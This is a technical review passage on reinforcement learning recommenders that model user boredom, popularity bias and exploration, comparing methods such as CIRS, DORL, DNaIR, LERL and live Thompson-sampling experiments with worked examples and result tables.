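The first of CIRS's three stages fits the user model to the log. DeepFM, a neural network widely used to predict clicks, estimates interest, and the same training estimates the sensitivities. For VirtualTaobao, training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded satisfaction. For KuaiRec, it raises the predicted satisfaction of each logged video above that of a sampled comparison video. The published formula for KuaiRec doesn't include how much of the logged video the user watched. Unless the sampling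 takes this into account, training provides little evidence of whether repetition made a video less enjoyable.

In the second stage, a policy trains on the fitted user model. After each recommendation, the model returns the predicted satisfaction as the reward. The policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The third stage tests the policy in a separate environment with an exit rule.

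The second stage needs its own exposure figures. Suppose the log shows that the commuter watched a prank clip, a cooking video and a guitar lesson, but the policy being trained shows three prank clips. The logged exposure no longer applies, so CIRS calculates it from the policy's own recommendations:

$$e_t^*(u,i) = \gamma^*\,\alpha_u\,\beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\left(-\frac{t-t_l^*}{\tau^*} \times \text{dist}(i,i_l^*)\right)$$

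The asterisks mark values from the simulated session. Gao and colleagues write this step as the intervention $do(E_t = e_t^*)$ because it replaces the logged overexposure with the overexposure the new policy would cause. In practice, this means putting a new history into the same formula, which can be done without causal notation for any user model that takes recent recommendations as an input.

The new formula also has a scale factor, γ*, which was 1 in the example above but which Gao and colleagues set to 10 in all their experiments. That lowers the predicted satisfaction to 0.04 for the third prank clip and 0.20 for the cooking video, so the cooking video's score is now 4.6 times the clip's instead of 1.4 times. They also chose τ* separately from τ, partly because the log measures time in seconds and the simulation counts steps. They searched for the values of both that worked best in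 the test environments. The boredom that the policy trains on therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices, rather than being estimated entirely from the log.

Unlike PD's adjustment, the intervention in CIRS does not remove popularity as a confounder. The CIRS graph has no variable for popularity, and Gao and colleagues point out that their method has to keep the effect of overexposure and give it the right value, rather than remove a confounder. If DeepFM overrates popular videos because the log contains more views of them, CIRS passes that error on to the policy.

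### Whether the predictions are counterfactual

Strictly, a counterfactual is a claim about how a past event would have gone under other conditions. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on causal reasoning, writes it as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have happened under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened. Even a controlled experiment alone cannot test such a claim, because nobody can rerun it on the same people under the other condition.

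According to the survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022), an analyst calculates a counterfactual by estimating the error terms from what actually happened, then changing the cause and predicting again. Suppose the model predicted that the commuter would watch 30% of the third prank clip, but the commuter watched only 10%, apparently because they were less keen than usual that evening. If the same 20-point shortfall would have applied to a first clip, the counterfactual prediction for that evening is 70% instead of the usual 90%. CIRS predicts 90% because it estimates no error terms.

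CIRS therefore estimates an interventional quantity, how satisfied such a user would be if overexposure were set to $e^*$. It is counterfactual in the looser sense that the survey describes, which is common in recommendation research, where researchers fit a simulator, change its input and call the output counterfactual.

Even the interventional answer is correct only if the true effect of repetition can be estimated from the log. But repetition in the log depends on interest, because an earlier recommender will have shown more prank clips to people who were enjoying them. The causal graph for CIRS leaves out this dependence, since it has no arrow from interest to overexposure. DeepFM can account for lasting differences between users, but not for interest that changes from one evening to the next.

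Suppose the commuter's interest in pranks is 0.8 on half of all evenings and 0.4 on the others, and that one earlier clip halves satisfaction, so $e$ is 1. The old recommender tracks this interest, playing an earlier clip on 80% of the high-interest evenings and 20% of the others. Average satisfaction with the next clip is then 0.36 after an earlier clip and 0.48 without one. Fitting a model that assumes constant interest will therefore give an $e$ of 0.33, a third of the true value.

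Fast scrolling can look like boredom in the logs, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so multiplying the estimate by ten isn't a justified correction. The survey warns that causal graphs drawn by hand may be wrong or leave out the real causes, and better data from the same recommender would not fix that.

To estimate $e$, a platform would have to choose the next video itself and randomise how soon a similar one follows. The *WatchLens* experiment controlled the list of videos beside the player, but participants still chose what to watch next, so how much repetition they saw depended partly on their interest.

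### Popular videos tire users faster

Gao and colleagues found that the fitted sensitivity α was higher for users with more recorded interactions, and that β was higher for videos with more interactions. They suggest that active users tire sooner because they have already seen many similar videos, and that the higher β of popular videos explains why hits go out of date quickly.

This gives CIRS an indirect way to counteract popularity bias. Suppose a popular prank clip has an interest of 0.9 and a β of 2, while an obscure one has an interest of 0.7 and a β of 1. At the start of a session, the popular clip scores higher, at 0.9 against 0.7. After one clip with the same tags, again with α and the scale factor at 1, the obscure one scores higher, at 0.35 against 0.30. But CIRS still recommends the popular clip first, even if popularity bias has inflated its interest score.

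The pattern may also be partly an artefact. If training starts every sensitivity at a low value, the values for popular videos and active users can move furthest because they have the most data. Active users may also scroll faster, which would look like a stronger dislike of repetition. Gao and colleagues report the pattern without testing these explanations.

### What the comparisons show

CIRS earned the highest cumulative reward in tests with sessions of up to 100 rounds on KuaiRec and 50 on VirtualTaobao. The most informative baseline, PPO trained on the same kind of user model without the overexposure term, became unstable on VirtualTaobao and got worse as training continued.

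On KuaiRec, both versions learned to keep users for all 100 rounds. A policy whose predicted rewards never fall with repetition can learn this only if something else discourages repetition during training, probably an exit rule in the practice sessions. CIRS outperformed the other version later in training by choosing videos that users watched more of. Its advantage therefore didn't come from longer sessions, where a model of boredom should help most.

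Gao and colleagues also tested DeepFM alone, DeepFM with each of three corrections (IPS, PD and DICE), and simple exploration rules, including UCB. For DeepFM and its corrected versions, they picked videos at random, favouring those with high scores, because always showing the top video would have ended sessions immediately. In the long tests, all these methods except purely random choice earned more reward per round than CIRS, but their sessions were much shorter. UCB did best at first, then settled on a few videos and ended with the shortest KuaiRec sessions and the highest reward per round.

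PD and DICE, which are designed to separate popularity from interest, produced shorter sessions than IPS. Correcting for popularity doesn't prevent repetition, because a viewer shown many obscure chess videos can still tire of them. Gao and colleagues did not measure how popular the recommended videos were, so their tests don't show whether modelling boredom reduces popularity bias.

In shorter tests, with at most 30 rounds on KuaiRec and 10 on VirtualTaobao, the overexposure term helped on KuaiRec but made little difference on VirtualTaobao, possibly because the exit rule there was more lenient than in the long test. Each VirtualTaobao recommendation is a list of 27 numbers between 0 and 1, and two random ones are about 2.1 apart on average. The long test ended a session if a new recommendation was less than 3 away from any of the last five, so nearly every random choice ended the session.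 The short test lowered the threshold to 1, which nearly every random choice would pass.

### When users are very sensitive

On KuaiRec, CIRS lost its lead at an exit window of four videos and did worse than DeepFM at five. Gao and colleagues explain that users this picky leave before the policy can explore.

On VirtualTaobao, CIRS also failed to beat the simpler methods at a distance threshold of 4 and fell behind them at 5, but at 5 no policy could get past the third recommendation. For three recommendations to all be at least 5 apart, their three squared distances would have to add up to at least 75. The most they can add up to is 54, because the squared differences in each of the 27 positions add up to at most 2.

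The KuaiRec failure may have more to do with training than with the method. *ROLeR* (2024) reran CIRS on KuaiRec with a four-video exit rule and a limit of 30 rounds, and CIRS reached the limit. The paper's own method, also called ROLeR, had similarly long sessions but a much higher reward per round. It replaces the user model's predicted rewards with the average recorded responses of similar users. *DARLR* (2025) refines this by reselecting the similar users at each training step. The table compares both with Gao and colleagues' 2023 method and with a policy trained on the test's true rewards. It omits CIRS because *ROLeR* reports the CIRS results only as curves.

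| Policy on KuaiRec | Cumulative reward | Rounds per session | Reward per round | Majority category domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' 2023 method | 20.5 | 26.7 | 0.77 | 37.9% |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 27.0 | 1.23 | 44.4% |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 27.4 | 1.26 | 48.7% |
| Trained on true rewards | 36.7 | 23.6 | 1.56 | 55.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from better estimates of interest rather than longer sessions. The policy trained on true rewards earned the most reward even though its sessions were the shortest in the table. *ROLeR* notes that it beat CIRS with a simpler learning algorithm and concludes that an accurate user model should come before an elaborate policy.

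The policies relied more on the dominant categories when the rewards were more accurate. So at least in this test, some of the preference for popular categories reflects what users actually watch. A method that minimized the share of these categories would lose reward.

A recommender can also provide variety without a learned model of boredom. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a language model picks the categories and a reinforcement learning policy picks items within them. However, the test still relies on a boredom rule written by researchers.

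### What the policy remembers about the user

A policy can avoid repetition only if its summary of the user includes what the user has just seen. Wang, Chen and Yao (2025), in *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation*, use causal reasoning to decide what this summary should keep. They train a helper policy that recommends a different item and so leads to a modified state. A second, already trained policy then recommends the same item in the original state and in the modified one. The helper earns

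$$\exp(-\lambda W_1)$$

where λ sets how strongly differences count. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of rewards, or the average amount by which rewards must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The helper therefore looks for changes to the state that leave the reward alone. Finally, an encoder learns to summarise the original and modified states in the same way, which removes the details that differ between them.

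On KuaiRec, adding this method to DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised cumulative reward from 9.2 to 14.2. Sessions stayed at about nine rounds, so the gain came from a higher reward per round. When Wang and colleagues replaced the helper's states with random ones, cumulative reward was only 10.4, which suggests that the selection matters.

The method may discard the information that a policy needs to avoid boring people. It compares only the next reward, and in a KuaiRec simulation the reward for a video is the recorded share watched, regardless of earlier videos. The record of recent categories affects the result only when the exit rule ends the session. An encoder could therefore discard most of that record, which would be consistent with sessions not getting longer. The encoder's published training objective also has a trivial solution, in which every state gets the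 same summary and the error falls to zero. The higher rewards suggest that this did not happen.

*On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (2024) presents an earlier method that starts from the parts of the state that recommendations influence. The method should keep the record of recent categories, because every recommendation changes that record.

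## Penalties and exploration that widen the policy

A policy can learn to vary its recommendations even if its user model includes neither popularity nor boredom. Designers can add a reward for variety, or they can use exploration, in which the recommender tries unfamiliar items on live users and learns from their responses. Changing the reward is easier, but only exploration produces new evidence about items that the logs rarely cover.

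### Adding entropy to a cautious policy

In 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, MOPO's uncertainty penalty shifted recommendations towards popular categories. Their method, Debiased model-based Offline RL (DORL), keeps that penalty and adds a term that depends on how varied the logged recommendations were.

The argument for this term starts from how a user model misleads a policy. Write $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{s}'$ for the response and next state that the model predicts, $r$ and $s'$ for the real ones, and $V$ for the reward the policy would really earn from a given state onwards. The mismatch for showing item $a$ in state $s$ is

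$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r} + \gamma V(\hat{s}')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation, $G$ equals the gap between predicted and real cumulative reward.

Suppose the model predicts that the commuter will watch 90% of a guitar lesson, but the commuter would really watch 60%. The immediate error is 0.3. The prediction also enters the record that serves as the state, so later recommendations start from a false entry. If the policy would go on to earn 5 from the false record and 4 from the true one, the later error is 1. At γ = 0.9 the mismatch is 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. In general,

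$$|G(s,a)| \le d_1 + \gamma d_V$$

where $d_1$ is the error in the immediate reward and $d_V$ the error in later value.

A penalty at least as large as $|G|$ would satisfy the condition for MOPO's guarantee, but $d_V$ is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues argue that penalising uncertainty makes it larger, because narrow recommendations lower long-term satisfaction. Ideally, enough data from a recommender that showed every item equally often would leave neither error. They therefore measure how far the logging policy $\pi_\beta$ was from a uniform choice $\pi_u$:

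$$P_E = -D_{KL}\left(\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_u(\cdot|s)\right) = H\left(\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\right) - \log|A|$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the logged recommendations in state $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of items. If the logs spread recommendations evenly over eight items, $P_E$ is 0. If one item got 90% and the other seven shared the rest equally, the entropy is 0.52 in natural logarithms, log 8 is 2.08, and $P_E$ is −1.56. The policy then trains on an adjusted reward:

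$$\text{adjusted reward} = \hat{r} + \lambda_2 P_E - \lambda_1 P_U$$

where $P_U$ is the uncertainty penalty.

The proof does not show that the entropy term covers $d_V$. In practice, Gao and colleagues also rescale the entropy to lie between 0 and 1, which turns the term from a penalty into a bonus. The adjusted reward can then exceed the predicted one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### How a bonus on states changes earlier choices

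The bonus depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every item the policy could show now. It affects the choice through the next state. Suppose a prank clip has a predicted reward of 0.8 and a cooking video 0.7. After prank clips, the old recommender nearly always showed more pranks, so the rescaled entropy there is 0.2. After cooking videos it showed many different things, and the entropy is 0.8. With $\lambda_2$ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all later rewards and bonuses equal, the prank clip is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.89 and the cooking video 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.06, so the policy picks the cooking video. With γ below one third it would pick the prank clip, so the method works only for a policy that gives enough weight to future rewards.

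Gao and colleagues estimate the entropy by searching the logs for places where the same recent items appeared, in any order, and counting what came next. They do this for the last item, the last two and so on, and add up the results. Because the counts pool all users, the entropy can be high even when each user's feed is narrow. This would happen if, after the same popular item, chess fans always got chess and guitar fans always got guitar.

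The bonus also favours paths through frequently shown videos, unless the software corrects for how often each video appears. A video that appears ten times in the logs can have at most ten different successors, which limits its entropy to 2.3, while one that appears 1,000 times can reach 6.9. Conditioning on more than one previous video doesn't help much, because KuaiRec's training log has only 12.5 million interactions to cover 57.5 million possible pairs of videos.

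### What DORL gained

The table compares DORL with MOPO and with MBPO, which trains on the same user model without either term. Each figure is an average over 100 test sessions after each of 200 training epochs, so it also reflects how quickly a method learned.

| | MBPO | MOPO | DORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec: cumulative reward | 12.0 ± 1.3 | 11.4 ± 1.8 | 20.5 ± 2.7 |
| KuaiRec: reward per round | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
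| KuaiRec: rounds per session | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| KuaiRec: majority category domination | 36.2% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| KuaiRand: cumulative reward | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 10.9 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 1.0 |
| KuaiRand: reward per round | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| KuaiRand: rounds per session | 25.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 |
| KuaiRand: majority category domination | 30.6% | 34.3% | 29.6% |

On KuaiRec, DORL's cumulative reward was 79% higher than MOPO's, entirely because its sessions lasted about twice as long. Users watched 14% less of each video with DORL than with MOPO. If every session had lasted 30 rounds regardless of repetition, the same rewards per round would have given MOPO a total of 26.8 and DORL 23.0. On KuaiRand, DORL also led, but the spreads of the results overlapped.

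On KuaiRec, MBPO recommended dominant categories slightly less often than DORL did, but its sessions were 11 rounds shorter, so low category domination again did not mean long sessions.

Raising $\lambda_2$ lengthened sessions and lowered category domination, which supports the idea behind the term. But Gao and colleagues picked the weights from 121 combinations, and the best $\lambda_2$ was 100 times larger on KuaiRec (5) than on KuaiRand (0.05). When $\lambda_2$ is 5, a modest difference in entropy can outweigh any plausible difference in predicted viewing.

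A bonus this large may also work simply because it rewards longer sessions. The paper's account of training suggests that practice sessions end after repetition. If so, every extra round brings another bonus, and the policy has an incentive to prolong the session by any means. A comparison run giving the same bonus in every state would show how much the entropy itself contributes.

### Rewarding diversity and novelty directly

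Other methods reward variety in the new policy's own recommendations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Promoting Deep Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Recommendation*, combine a fixed measure of how similar items are with relevance scores that a policy learns. They put both into a determinantal point process, which favours sets of relevant but dissimilar items. In its standard form, two items with relevance $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ score

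$$q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - s^2)$$

Two prank clips, each with relevance 0.9, score only 0.06 as a pair because their similarity is 0.95. Replacing one with a cooking video of relevance 0.6 raises the score to 0.29, because the video's similarity to the remaining clip is only 0.1. *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds* instead adds reinforcement learning layers to existing recommenders and trains them for accuracy, diversity and novelty together.

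*Relieving Popularity Bias in Interactive Recommendation* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DNaIR, whose reward combines the similarity, diversity and quality of items. A small bonus for diversity changes a recommendation only when the predicted rewards are close. Suppose a policy earns an extra 0.2 for showing any category the user has not yet seen in the session. If another prank clip has a predicted reward of 0.6 and a first chess video 0.5, the bonus raises chess to 0.7 and the policy shows it. If the predictions were 0.9 and 0.3, the bonus would raise chess only to 0.5, and the policy would still show the prank clip.

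*Fairness Begins with State* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that DNaIR did much better than DORL on KuaiSim, a simulator built from Kuaishou data. In sessions of up to 30 rounds on KuaiRec, DNaIR earned 17.7 and DORL 7.5. BCQ earned 15.0, whereas in Gao and colleagues' test it had earned only 2.1 against DORL's 20.5.

The tests differ in several ways, including when users leave. Users in Lu and colleagues' 2026 study leave after too many popular videos, while those in Gao and colleagues' test leave after repeated categories. A policy that recommends only the most popular videos from many categories would pass Gao and colleagues' rule but fail Lu and colleagues'. DORL did favour popular videos in the 2026 study. The absolute difference in exposure between the most popular 20% of videos and the rest was 0.47 for DORL, 0.08 for DNaIR and 0.02 for BCQ. If exposure means each group's share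 of all recommendations, even a difference of zero gives a popular video four times the exposure of an unpopular one on average.

DNaIR's result was also fragile. With a limit of 50 rounds instead of 30, its KuaiRec sessions lengthened only from 21.7 to 23.8 rounds, and the exposure difference rose to 0.66.

### Letting a language model choose the categories

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* describes LERL, in which a language model, Llama-3-8B, picks the next categories based on which ones the user has seen and how the user responded. A policy trained by PPO then chooses six items, with higher scores for items in those categories. After each session, the language model writes a short reflection on what worked. Later prompts include three reflections from a pool of 200, and those from sessions with high cumulative reward are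 more likely to appear.

The tests allowed up to 20 rounds. Whenever two consecutive lists shared a category, the user's remaining budget fell by one extra round.

| | KuaiRand: rounds | KuaiRand: reward per round | KuaiRand: cumulative | KuaiRec: rounds | KuaiRec: reward per round | KuaiRec: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 14.4 | 0.59 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 0.68 | 8.0 |
| DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.72 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 0.71 | 9.2 |
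| LERL | 17.2 | 0.72 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |

Under this rule, a policy that repeats a category in every list still gets 11 rounds. On KuaiRec, LERL's sessions lasted 5.4 rounds beyond that minimum and DNaIR's lasted 2.1, a larger relative difference than the raw lengths suggest. LERL earned 10% less reward per round than DNaIR on KuaiRec, and its total was higher only because its sessions were longer.

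LERL has an advantage in such a test because its language model directly controls the categories that the exit rule counts. The model's reflections also come from simulated sessions, so it can learn the rule from them. Removing the category planner shortened sessions substantially, which confirms that the planner provides the variety but doesn't show that real users would want it. The tests did not measure how popular the recommended items were.

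### Giving videos exposure at the right age

A reward for novelty treats all unpopular videos alike, but some are unpopular because they are new and others because people have lost interest. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*, use a video's life stage to distinguish the two groups. They tracked the share of each video that viewers watched as it aged. In both KuaiRec and KuaiRand, more than 90% of videos peaked within seven days. They then defined three stages: growth, maturity and decline. Among popular videos, the share watched was lower in decline than in growth, by 43% on KuaiRec and 16% on KuaiRand.

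A video's age alone may not explain the fall in viewing. A recommender that first shows a video to the people most likely to enjoy it must later show it to people who care less about the subject, so viewing would fall even if the video stayed just as appealing.

The LHRL system predicts each video's life stage from its viewing history. One policy sets weights for life stages and for popular and unpopular videos, and another chooses videos under those weights to earn clicks. The reward for showing unpopular videos is smaller for users who favour popular ones.

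In KuaiSim sessions of up to 20 rounds on KuaiRec, LHRL earned a cumulative reward of 15.6, compared with 13.8 for the best rival and 13.2 for LHRL without the life-stage reward. Removing the life-stage reward also increased the difference in exposure between popular and unpopular videos from 0.009 to 0.037. On KuaiRand, LHRL earned 12.7 with the life-stage reward and 9.7 without it, but results varied by more than 2 between runs. Adding the life-stage reward to an existing method, SAC4IR, raised its cumulative reward from 11.4 to 12.3 on KuaiRec and made no difference on KuaiRand.

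Lu and colleagues (2025) motivate the method partly by the need to give new videos early exposure. However, the trained policy showed more mature videos and fewer declining ones, and kept exposure of growing videos low and steady. This reduces stale content but does little for new videos.

### Why ordinary tests undervalue exploration

All the methods so far learned from logs or simulated users. On a live platform, the harm from exploration is visible because some users see videos they don't like, while the benefits arrive later and partly go to other people. An ordinary A/B test randomly divides the users but keeps one catalogue for everybody. If users in the exploring group discover a good new video, the recommender can then show it to the control group, so the difference between the groups leaves out the benefit of the discovery. The test group is also too small, because if 5% of users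 explore the entire catalogue, a new video gets a twentieth of the trial views it would get after a full launch.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. On a short-video platform with billions of users, they gave each group of users its own part of the catalogue, in proportion to the group's size, so that 5% of users, for example, would explore 5% of the videos. They could also keep all of one creator's videos in the same part, so that the creator's success there could not spill over into another.

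The exploring group had dedicated slots for new and little-watched videos, chosen for their similarity to what each user had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete normally. The researchers counted only its success after that point.

| Positive responses after exploration ended | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
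|---|---|
| More than 100 in 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 in 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 in 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million in 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million in 3 months | +53.8% |

The similar gains at the three highest levels suggest that exploration found future hits as well as modest successes. The seven-day gains widened over time because creators in the exploring group responded by producing more videos that found an audience, an effect that a test on users alone misses.

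The link between a larger pool of successful videos and user satisfaction is less direct. Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in a test group for four weeks. Fewer people had a satisfying visit each day, as predicted from survey responses. The drop grew over time and was roughly proportional to the loss of discoverable videos. They infer that adding such videos would help, but acknowledge that the benefit might level off. Hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so the experiment is not quite the reverse of discovering new ones.

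### Exploring where the system is uncertain

Dedicated slots explore every new video in the same way. Su and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which ranks videos by random draws from the range of plausible predictions. For a user–video pair that the ranking network describes by a list of numbers φ, the draw comes from a normal distribution:

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\phi^\top\beta,\; \sigma^2\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi\right)$$

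The mean is the usual prediction. The matrix Σ accumulates the descriptions of past examples, so the variance is small for pairs that resemble many earlier ones and large for unfamiliar pairs.

Suppose a popular video has a predicted score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an obscure one has a predicted score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With MOPO's penalty, the popular video always ranks first. Under Thompson sampling, the obscure one ranks first about 16% of the time. If showing the obscure video more often confirms its score of 0.50 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, it will almost never rank first.

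In the live system, uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, with rank correlations of −0.35 with age and −0.26 with popularity. Over six weeks, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new they were, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. When the researchers also divided the catalogue, the number of videos with more than 100 positive responses in seven days rose by 5.3%, a much smaller increase than with dedicated slots.

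Exploration also improves the training data, but an ordinary test can't show this because both groups' models learn from the same logs. In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained one model only on data from an exploring system and another only on data from the usual system, then used both in the same non-exploring recommender. The model trained on exploratory data was less uncertain and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Because neither model was used with exploration, this is good evidence that the exploratory data were better.

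### Predicting which exploration will pay

A platform can save users some poor recommendations by estimating which unfamiliar categories they would enjoy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimation for User Interest Exploration on Recommender Systems*, treat a category's share of the recommendation list as a treatment and its click rate as the outcome. For a user who has never seen guitar videos, they look at similar users who have, and estimate the click rate at each level of exposure. Inverse propensity weights correct for the fact that the old recommender gave more guitar videos to people likely to click on them. The method then chooses the shares $t_c$ that maximise

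$$\sum_c t_c \times \text{click rate}_c(t_c), \qquad \sum_c t_c = 1$$

Suppose a list has five places. If it holds five prank clips, each with a 40% chance of being clicked, the expected number of clicks is 2. If it holds three prank clips with a 50% chance each and two guitar lessons with a 45% chance each, the expected number is 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.

These curves are hard to estimate from sparse logs, and a simpler version worked better on all three test datasets. It estimates how much one extra place would change a category's click rate, then adds a multiple of that change to the ordinary scores. The method sets an absent category's click rate to zero, so an absent category with an estimated rate of 36% gets a boost of 0.36, while a category already on the list with a constant rate of 36% gets none. Much of the method's effect may come from this built-in preference for missing categories,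 with similar users' clicks determining which ones are added.

The table shows recall in the top ten on KuaiRec. An unexpected video is one outside the user's three most common categories.

| | All videos | Unexpected videos | Unpopular videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 8.70% | 9.49% | 8.75% |
| Re-ranking for diversity (MMR) | 7.84% | 8.64% | 7.89% |
| Exploration by uncertainty (LinUCB) | 8.97% | 9.86% | 9.01% |
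| Estimated exposure effects | 9.14% | 9.99% | 9.20% |

Re-ranking for diversity found fewer of the unexpected videos that users liked, so a varied list does not necessarily explore a user's tastes in a useful way. Part of this loss was deliberate, because Chen and colleagues tuned the diversity methods for maximum variety and accepted a drop of up to 10% in recall. The last column is a weak measure of popularity bias because it counts the bottom 90% of videos as unpopular, so its figures nearly match those for all videos. The test also scored single lists, so it cannot show whether newly discovered interests last.

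### What the extra variety costs

The simulated gains often depend on accepting less immediate reward in return for a longer session. On KuaiRec, DORL gets less viewing per video than MOPO, so its sessions must last at least 16% longer to make up the difference. A strict exit rule makes that extra length easy to achieve. It is less certain with real users, since the students in Kim and Lee's experiment watched longer when the adjacent videos all came from one category.

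In live exploration, the people shown an unproven video have a worse experience if it is poor, while later viewers and the creator get much of the benefit if it is good. Thompson sampling limits the harm by showing a video less often once there is clear evidence that it is poor. Dedicated slots produced a far larger increase in discoverable videos, but they keep taking space from recommendations backed by more evidence.

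Choosing the size of the bonus also means deciding how much variety users should get. *DARLR* adjusts its uncertainty penalty during training using statistics about similar users, which removes one fixed setting, but designers must still decide how much viewing time to give up for a more varied feed. Live tests of different exploration rates should report results separately for people with narrow interests, because a rate that suits the average user could still fill a chess fan's feed with unwanted videos.
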